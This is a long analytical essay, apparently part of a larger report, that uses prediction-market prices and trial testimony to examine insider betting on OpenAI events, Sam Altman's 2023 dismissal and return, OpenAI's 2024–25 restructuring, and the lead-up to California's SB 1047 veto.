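The strongest evidence is that OpenAI fired the employee mentioned earlier. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of a Wired report on the firing. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid this. It didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades concerned a release date, whether they moved a price or how much the employee made.

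The rest of the evidence is statistical. Polymarket's public records identify traders only by their digital wallet address. Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data, looked for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on Altman's job and on the releases of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. For example, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet from it again.

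In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, said that so many new wallets making the same bet raises a "real question" about whether the secret was getting out. He didn't claim to have identified the owners.

A winning bet from a new account is weak evidence of insider trading. Suppose 1,000 new accounts bet on release dates and 20 of them belong to insiders. If 95% of the insiders win and 30% of the others do, the winners are 19 insiders and 294 other people, so only about 6% of winning accounts belong to insiders. A cluster like the one before the browser launch is much more suspicious, but one person could own all 13 wallets, or several outsiders could have noticed the same public clue. To know how often such clusters form without inside information, someone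 would have to count the similar ones that bet on the wrong outcome.

The GPT-5.2 bets described earlier are less convincing. Kubinec doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI would risk a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. This is a fair point about those bets, but OpenAI later dismissed an employee, which shows that at least one person took such a risk.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading, and Gizmodo quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". The argument is that insiders' bets move the price, which everyone else can then see for free. Kalshi takes the opposite position and has banned two people it accused of insider trading.

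Coplan's argument helps outsiders who want to influence a release only if the price moves early enough for them to act. Forty hours is too short to organise a campaign. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a price change reflects an insider's bet or a rumour. In April 2026, the odds that OpenAI would announce GPT-5.5 by April 23 rose from 64% to 93% within a week, according to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026). Miller attributes the rise to a leak through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI released the model on April 23, the day her article appeared.

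Companies can get more from insiders' knowledge than outsiders can. Kubinec notes that Google and Anthropic have run internal markets where employees bet fake money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. A manager who sees the odds of finishing on time fall to 30% can still add staff or change the plan.

### The leaked extinction statement

The clearest example of insiders trading on an AI announcement involves play money and a public statement rather than a model release. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

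Ten days earlier, a Manifold user who knew about the plan had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the May price from 50% to 10%, and then traders with inside knowledge started buying. One trader later said he had seen the text, the signatories and the release date, and had told two others, who also bet.

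The Center asked the market's creator to delete it. He sold his shares, then passed the request to Manifold without saying who had made it, and Manifold declined. He also hid some comments and changed his username, all of which drew more attention to the market. Meanwhile, several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply without revealing how confident they were. They and others filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the high price was part of the joke.

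One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. He noticed that a suspected insider would pay up to 90% for the June and July contracts but much less for May, and inferred that the date was still uncertain. The day before publication, he put the chance of a statement at 55% by the end of May and 90% to 95% by the later deadlines. He had bet against May and lost. Outsiders had worked out at least a week ahead that a statement was coming, but the insiders had hidden the date well enough to mislead him.

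This undermines the idea that insiders' trades automatically inform everyone else, since traders who know a secret make more money if the price stays wrong while they buy. The leak also threatened the plans of the Center, an outside group trying to influence AI policy. Its director said early publicity could have left it without a press release or prepared statement for journalists.

### What outsiders could still change

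By the winter before GPT-5, an outside group could have used the Metaculus range to prepare for a release between May and September 2025. It would have had months of notice but would have had to stay ready for five months. With GPT-6, a group that planned to be ready when the autumn 2025 range began would have missed the start of the rollout by more than three weeks.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra on August 1 was a better signal. It came 33 days before the rollout, which is too late for a campaign that needs eight weeks but early enough for a standing team that needs one week. Such a team would probably have had a better chance of getting access limits than a later date, because OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI was also giving the model to selected organisations first, so it could change the terms for everyone else after September 3.

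Outside testers who get a model before its release are in a stronger position than other outsiders because they can find problems the company doesn't know about, but they often have little time. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, which may be enough to find a dangerous behaviour but leave little time to fix it. Some observers say safety testing delayed GPT-4 by six to eight months. If so, testers had a much better chance to affect that model, but OpenAI may have needed most of those months anyway to make it useful.

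Competition from rivals has also changed OpenAI's release dates, although the case of GPT-5.2 suggests that it tends to make releases earlier. A group that wants more testing before a launch may therefore have to watch Google's schedule as well as OpenAI's.

On September 5, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) gave the next version of Astra a 29% chance of release by the end of October, on total trading of $1. OpenAI had planned an October release but later shelved it because of what its internal safety tests found. No forecast of the date could have revealed those findings. An outside group that knew the planned date could have prepared for the launch, but a tester who could show OpenAI a similar failure might have helped to stop it.

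## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back less than five days later. Almost nobody outside the board knew the dismissal was coming. Journalists and traders followed the decision about his return hour by hour, while employees, Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to change their minds.

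OpenAI's structure let the directors dismiss Altman. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company where the staff worked. Investors in the company had no vote on who led it. *Betting on Sam Altman*, from The Investor's Podcast, adds that OpenAI's agreement with investors promised no return on their capital.

### What people inside OpenAI knew

The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent. The three independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it.

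Much of what we know about their discussions comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said the process began when he confided in her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

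In October 2025, Sutskever testified (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that the independent directors had asked him for screenshots, and that he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

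Even a well-placed insider could have misjudged how Sutskever would vote. In October, Toner published a paper praising the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival, and Altman tried to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had supported her removal at one point, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

Murati learned of the dismissal about a day ahead, according to *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, a forum page where commenters collected press reports. Altman received a text on Thursday night asking him to talk at noon on Friday, and the directors dismissed him on that call. Microsoft heard minutes before the public did. Nothing in Altman's public schedule suggested trouble. He had hosted OpenAI's first developer conference eleven days before his dismissal, and Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reports that he seemed in good spirits at a dinner that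 Wednesday.

The witnesses were describing a bitter dispute years later, and some had reasons to defend their part in it. Altman testified there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

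### How surprising the dismissal was

Manifold traders had been betting since September on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), an Astral Codex Ten post, reports that the odds were steady until they collapsed on November 17. The copy of the chart embedded in the post seemed to show them sliding from October, which the post attributes to a display bug. Someone who saw only that copy could have concluded that traders had sensed trouble weeks before the dismissal.

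*Mantic Monday* describes the path but doesn't give the price, so the table calculates the surprise for three plausible prices. The last column spreads the chance of a departure evenly over the 59 or so weeks that remained until the end of 2024.

| Price before the dismissal | Implied chance that he leaves by the end of 2024 | Surprise if he leaves at any time | Surprise if he leaves in that particular week |
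|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.3 bits | 8.2 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 9.2 bits |
| 95% | 5% | 4.3 bits | 10.2 bits |

At any of these prices, more than half of the surprise comes from the date. A dismissal was probably more surprising than the prices imply, because they also covered resignation, illness and every other way of leaving. A base rate gives a similar answer. Altman had run OpenAI for about 245 weeks without being dismissed by the board, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of dismissal in the next week at 1 in 247, a surprise of about 8 bits.

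A forecaster who knew Altman's history might have estimated a higher chance. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that senior employees at Loopt, his first company, had twice appealed to its board about him. Sutskever's memo claimed that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behaviour, though Sutskever had heard this only from Murati and hadn't checked it. But even tripling the weekly chance would have reduced the surprise by only 1.6 bits.

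The Manifold traders' forecast turned out to be right despite the dismissal. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* counted a departure followed by a return as a "yes", and Altman was still CEO at the end of 2024. A price of 90% therefore earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although outsiders could not have foreseen the dismissal from it.

Shareholders were surprised too. OpenAI made its announcement about half an hour before the American stock market closed, and Robison reports that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7%, reducing its market value by nearly $47 billion. That was more than three times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Investors had thought the dismissal very unlikely, so the share price can't have reflected much of it beforehand. The fall also reflects their guesses about what would happen next and any unrelated news that afternoon.

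The board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", so outsiders had to guess why it had fired him. By early December, the leading answers on a large Manifold market were all roughly the same, that the board believed Altman had manipulated its members to get rid of Toner. *The New Yorker* had reported something similar. Toner's later testimony suggests that the traders were right about part of the explanation but wrong to treat it as complete.

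### Forecasts of his return

Talks about bringing Altman back began within a day. That weekend, a commenter on *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* noted that Manifold traders gave Altman a 50% chance of returning. On Sunday, Robison (2023) reported in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* that Murati, by then interim chief executive, planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. But the board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. After news of Shear's appointment, Polymarket traders gave Altman a 10% chance of returning, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters*.

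The Polymarket price was 55% about a day later, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. *Betting on Sam Altman*, Gutierrez and O'Malley's emailed edition of the Investor's Podcast newsletter, gives two Tuesday prices from Kalshi, which had opened its contract only on Monday afternoon.

| Time | Market | Chance of a return | Surprise when he returned |
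|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend talks | Manifold | 50% | 1.0 bit |
| After Shear's appointment on Sunday | Polymarket | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| Monday's low, by midday | Polymarket | 18% | 2.5 bits |
| Monday afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% | 0.9–1.1 bits |
| Late Monday | Polymarket | 55% | 0.9 bits |
| Tuesday morning | Kalshi | 59% | 0.8 bits |
| Late Tuesday afternoon | Kalshi | 78% | 0.4 bits |

The biggest story on Monday was that most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit unless the directors resigned. Their threat is the most likely reason for the rise from 18% to about 50%, but CoinDesk doesn't report the timing of the rise precisely enough to confirm this. CoinDesk links the evening's rise to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was in intensive negotiations to reunite its staff.

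Traders seem to have underestimated how quickly the board would give in. Late on Monday, a separate Polymarket contract implied a 68% chance that Shear would be chief executive at the end of the week. That leaves at most 32% for Altman's return by then, so at least 23 points of the 55% on Altman would have to come from later weeks. Few people traded the Shear contract, so the two prices may have been inconsistent. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday evening, San Francisco time. Kalshi's price had still been below 80% that afternoon, so by the 80% rule described earlier, the public lead time was only a few hours.

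The 10% price on Sunday night may have been reasonable. The board had just chosen another CEO, and Microsoft soon said that it would hire Altman. Altman couldn't tell how the talks were going either. Trial evidence shows that he texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman on Friday, but by Monday he had signed the letter asking for him back. An insider couldn't have leaked the outcome on Sunday if the directors had not yet decided to reinstate Altman.

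The Polymarket contract was also small. Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI* lists 225 traders and $367,000 in total trading, so one well-informed person, perhaps the owner of the suspicious new wallet described earlier, could have moved the price.

### Who had leverage

In the earlier model of influence, everyone outside the board had almost no chance of learning about the dismissal in time. Once it was public, everyone knew about it and could see that the decision was open again. From then on, outsiders' influence depended on whether they could give or deny the directors something the directors needed.

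The directors had the legal right to appoint any chief executive they liked, but they couldn't make the employees work for that person. By Tuesday, 95% of the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft. The board received reports that Altman and Brockman had helped to organise this resistance. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the two were calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup".

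The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been exploring a sale of existing shares that would value it at $80 billion to $90 billion, and the shares would be worth far less if everyone left. Some people signed the letter for reasons other than admiration for Altman. According to a press report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

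Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering them jobs together, so that no employee had to worry about quitting alone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also said publicly on Friday that its agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need", so Microsoft could claim that it could carry on without OpenAI. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the trial, note that Nadella met the board. They also report that the former director Shivon Zilis recalled him saying Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis took this as a claim of complete control, which Microsoft did not formally have.

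Other investors pushed hard for Altman's return but had less to threaten with. They couldn't vote the directors out, and their most useful allies were the employees, whose shares would also lose value.

The directors' worst misjudgment seems to have been about how their own executives would react. *Time* reported that they expected pressure from investors but not such resistance inside the company, partly because senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman. Murati had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, yet she wanted Altman back and later testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission,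 a position that few of the people whose work the board depended on were likely to accept.

The directors still had their votes and used them to bargain. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who were acceptable to both sides, joined as new directors, and Altman came back without a seat. The board changes were easier to foresee than Altman's return. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy had reported the likely terms during the weekend in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*. Metaculus' *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023) opened on Monday and had a final forecast of 93%.

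### Did secrecy protect the decision?

The case for secrecy is that the directors needed all four of their votes. If Sutskever had changed his mind before Friday, the board would have been split three to three and Altman would probably have stayed. Sutskever changed sides within three days under pressure from colleagues, so he might well have done so earlier if Altman had known about the plan. Altman was already trying to remove Toner, which also gave the directors a reason to hurry.

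However, secrecy only helped the directors win the vote, and their decision also had to last. Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a secret, unprepared dismissal has a 90% chance of passing and a 20% chance of lasting if it passes, or 18% overall. Consulting executives and Microsoft first might cut the chance of passing to 40% but raise the chance of lasting to 60%, or 24% overall. With these numbers, consultation would be the better choice as long as the chance of passing stayed above 30%.

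The directors could have written a fuller explanation and chosen a lasting successor without telling anyone outside the group. Instead they appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and CoinDesk relays a report that they also offered the job to Anthropic's chief executive as part of a proposed merger. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and the board "inexperienced".

Checking the evidence would have been harder to do quietly. Sutskever's memo repeated a claim that Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever hadn't spoken to that colleague. Asking the colleague might have alerted Altman. Sutskever later said that secondhand knowledge should lead to "further investigation".

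The need for secrecy also can't explain why the directors said so little after Friday afternoon, when Altman already knew he had been dismissed. Commenters on *OpenAI facts from a weekend* report that the board cited legal reasons. The board may also have wanted to protect the executives who had complained in confidence. One commenter argued that public opinion shifted towards the board whenever a plausible explanation came out. A better explanation might have won over some employees, but Microsoft's job offer and the staff's financial interest in Altman's return would have remained.

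The dismissal now looks less successful than *Mantic Monday* suggested in December 2023. It said the directors might have achieved something despite the humiliation, because Altman could otherwise have taken full control of the board. An outside law firm reviewed the dismissal, and in March 2024 a committee of the new board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, in a statement quoted on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team*. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman regained his seat on the board. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had also broken up Campbell's team and its other long-term safety team.

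## OpenAI's change of corporate structure, 2024 to 2025

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control over the business. It published the plan in December 2024, dropped the most disputed part in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. Several outside actors tried to change the terms during the thirteen months between the first press report and the final agreements.

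### What the nonprofit controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would cost about $10 billion. To attract investors, it created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could collect profits only up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit.

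This structure gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's future, because both supervise charities and the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

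### The plan, the reversal and the agreements

On September 25, 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to remove its core business from the nonprofit board's control. OpenAI raised money from investors soon afterwards and had two years to complete the conversion, according to Intelligize's *5 Questions Raised by OpenAI's For-Profit Shift*.

OpenAI (2024) confirmed the plan on December 27. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares.

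On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the profit caps.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is dated October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to the restructuring, and OpenAI completed it. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the nonprofit's 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion.

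### Forecasts of restructuring and forecasts of lost control

The question of whether OpenAI would restructure had a different answer from the similar-sounding question of whether the nonprofit would lose control.

Polymarket ran a market on whether OpenAI would become a for-profit by the end of 2025, and its rules counted any public benefit corporation as a "yes". The trades that Struct lists were at 99.9 cents, which suggests traders already knew the outcome, so these trades aren't evidence of foresight. David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, predicted that OpenAI would not be able to convert in 2025, which was wrong by Polymarket's rules. All-In Predictions rewords his claim as being about a "fully conventional" for-profit company, and he was arguably right on that version.

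Five days before OpenAI published its plan, Metaculus' *Before 2026, will OpenAI's commercial operations cease to be governed* gave a 90% chance that the nonprofit board would stop governing the business by the end of 2025. By September 2025, four months after OpenAI's reversal, the estimate had fallen to 3%, according to Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors* (2020). On the most natural reading of the outcome, the nonprofit kept control, so the first forecast was wrong and the second was right. Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* and *Will the for-profit arm of OpenAI be shut down or otherwise separated* covered similar questions. The table gives the Brier scores for both possible answers, because people still disagree about whether the nonprofit kept control.

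| Date | Source | Chance of lost control or separation | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | Metaculus | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| September 17, 2025 | Metaculus | 3% | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| November 1, 2025 | Manifold, separation | 11% | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| December 6, 2025 | Manifold, control | 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |

The last two forecasts came after the restructuring, so they mostly predicted how someone would interpret the rules. On October 28, the creator of the Manifold market on control said that the nonprofit would count as having lost control if its only control came from its shares. A day later, the creator judged that the nonprofit had not lost control.

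In December 2024, the 33 Metaculus forecasters understood OpenAI's intentions but mistakenly left only a 10% chance for everything that could stop or delay the plan. A forecaster who listed the remaining hurdles, as one would for a bill, would have included two attorneys general, a lawsuit by Elon Musk and negotiations with Microsoft. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of clearing each of these four in time, and the chances were independent, its overall chance was 66%. OpenAI's two-year deadline also ran until the autumn of 2026, well after the question closed.

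The nonprofit's stake surprised people less. Manifold's *Will the OpenAI Non-Profit become a major AI Safety research funder?* described an expectation that the nonprofit would receive 10% to 25% of the shares in return for giving up control. It received 26% and formally kept control.

### How outsiders used the notice

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, two weeks after the Reuters report. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with Bonta's. By January 2025, Bonta's office had asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup (2025). Unlike a new campaign, both offices already had lawyers and legal powers when the news broke.

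Other outside actors could write letters or go to court:

- Musk had sued OpenAI in August 2024 and went on to oppose the plan. He also asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta refused, as OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the federal court in April.
- Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to block the conversion in December 2024, according to The News International.
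- Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, publicly asked how the plan would distribute voting rights. He also argued that product decisions, including safety measures, should serve the nonprofit's mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports his objections.
- More than 50 Californian organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion and protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.
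- Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, published an open letter to both attorneys general in April 2025. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned that they would lose their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. It urged them to make OpenAI explain why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

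OpenAI (2025) answered the coalition's petition in a letter to Bonta on May 15, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. It rejected the petition's legal arguments, saying many of them "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

### The conditions and who had asked for them

The table groups the main conditions in the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The last column lists only requests described above.

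| Condition | December 2024 plan | Earlier request |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit would be a shareholder | Brundage asked about voting rights |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Directors would balance the two | Brundage wanted safety decisions to serve the mission |
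| A nonprofit committee oversees safety and can halt a release | Not mentioned | Close to Brundage's request |
| Executives meet California's attorney general quarterly, and the nonprofit gives him 21 days' notice before agreeing to major changes | Not mentioned | Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to preserve their power |
| The terms are financially fair to the nonprofit | Independent advisers would value its shares | The coalition wanted its assets protected |
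| The corporation adopts the OpenAI Charter, including a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | Not mentioned | None |
| Most directors are independent, and the company reports publicly on its mission every year | Not mentioned | None |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Not mentioned | None |
| The corporation gives the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs | Not mentioned | None |
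| The headquarters stay in California, and OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers | Not mentioned | None |

The nonprofit must also approve any change to the corporation's mission and any sale of its material assets. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

The matches between the letters and the agreements are weak evidence of influence. Nonprofit control and supervision by the attorneys general were features of the old structure, so any letter that objected to losing them would match agreements that kept them. An unusual new term that appeared first in a letter and then in the agreements would be better evidence. The Charter isn't such a term, because OpenAI had written it years earlier, although a lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's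 Restructuring*, 2025).

Outsiders also lost several arguments. Musk and Meta failed to block the conversion. OpenAI removed the profit caps and dropped an earlier commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed.

### Notice, authority and other explanations

OpenAI said it left the nonprofit in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. The Delaware announcement credited the "engagement and prompting" of Jennings and Bonta and didn't mention campaigners. The campaigners thanked their supporters and the attorneys general. Each account suits whoever gave it, but all three mention the attorneys general.

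Jennings's review began six months before the April open letter, so the letter can't have caused the review. It may have strengthened her position. OpenAI reversed its plan within weeks of the letter, but the reversal could equally have come from talks already close to agreement.

Legal authority is a better explanation than advance notice for why only the attorneys general won binding conditions. Notice can't explain the difference, because Musk, Meta and the attorneys general all knew about the plan by the end of 2024. Musk had plenty of money and lawyers, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta refused to let him sue on the state's behalf. The comparison is imperfect because Musk and Meta made a much bigger request, to stop the conversion entirely.

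The attorneys general could also have hurt OpenAI just by suing it. Musk's case took 21 months from filing to verdict. A state lawsuit filed in May 2025 that took as long would have ended in February 2027, months after the investors' deadline. OpenAI therefore had good reason to settle even if it expected to win.

Notice still mattered because it gave the attorneys general time to use that authority. OpenAI formally notified California of the final transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, at most 17 days before the agreement. If the attorneys general had first heard of the plan then, they would have had little time to value the assets and negotiate detailed terms. They could have sued instead, but the result might have been cruder. However, OpenAI would probably have approached them earlier even without a leak. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* argues that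 any restructuring was always going to face their oversight.

OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain points out that founders often use such powers to protect their position. This motive makes it harder to credit the attorneys general with the whole reversal, though it doesn't explain the detailed safety conditions.

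The outcome was probably due mostly to the authority of the attorneys general, which the long notice made more effective. The letters may have influenced particular terms, but no public evidence separates their effect from that of the negotiations.

### How much control the nonprofit kept

After the May reversal, Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman said it was good enough for investors to keep funding the company. Both statements could be true if investors cared more about the profit caps than about who controlled the board.

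Altman had said the profit caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many competitors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* similarly argued that if OpenAI no longer expected enormous profits, the caps would be irrelevant and investors would have no reason to want them removed. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the first investors would reach their cap by 2035. If that was about right, the nonprofit gave up something valuable, and it's unclear whether its new shares made up for it. The nonprofit also received a warrant for more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

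Some critics considered the nonprofit's remaining control almost worthless. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* said that, in many ways, the company could end up making the decisions.

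The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares and doesn't depend on the size of its 26% stake. The Fletcher School (2026) confuses ownership with voting rights when it argues that this stake means the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

Not For Private Gain makes the more precise criticism that the outcome is a substantial improvement on the December plan but worse than the old structure, under which the nonprofit managed the whole business. When the restructuring took effect, every director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, which made it hard for the nonprofit to supervise the company independently. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow share ownership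 and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

Some later evidence counts against Weissman's view. Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said the company didn't resist. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) notes, however, that the public doesn't know when or why these delays happened, so they may have been minor or may have happened before the restructuring.

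### Musk's verdict and the first year of the agreements

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in 2026, could have undone the restructuring. He wanted Altman removed and the 2025 changes reversed, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On May 18, the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. He said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier.

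The jury answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

Other opponents tried to change the law after the agreements. In late 2025, a campaign group and the mother of an OpenAI employee who had died backed a California ballot measure aimed at the conversion, according to Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will the proponent of the California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (2025). The transaction had already closed, and reversing it would have been much harder than changing the plan in early 2025.

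By September 2026, the nonprofit's shares were worth nearly $200 billion, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the campaigners asked it to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its powers after the sale. OpenAI had added two directors since the restructuring, but both sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI had until October 28, 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

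## California's veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature and governor have to act on bills by published deadlines, whereas OpenAI could have restructured at almost any time. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have regulated the largest AI models. The legislature had until August 31, 2024, to pass it, and Governor Gavin Newsom then had until September 30 to sign or veto it. He vetoed it on September 29. Supporters and opponents had known for months roughly when he would decide, but his choice was much harder to predict.

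### What the bill required

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered some expensive modified versions of those models. A developer would have had to:

- secure the model, build a way to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol before starting to train it
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
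- withhold the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers without retaliation.

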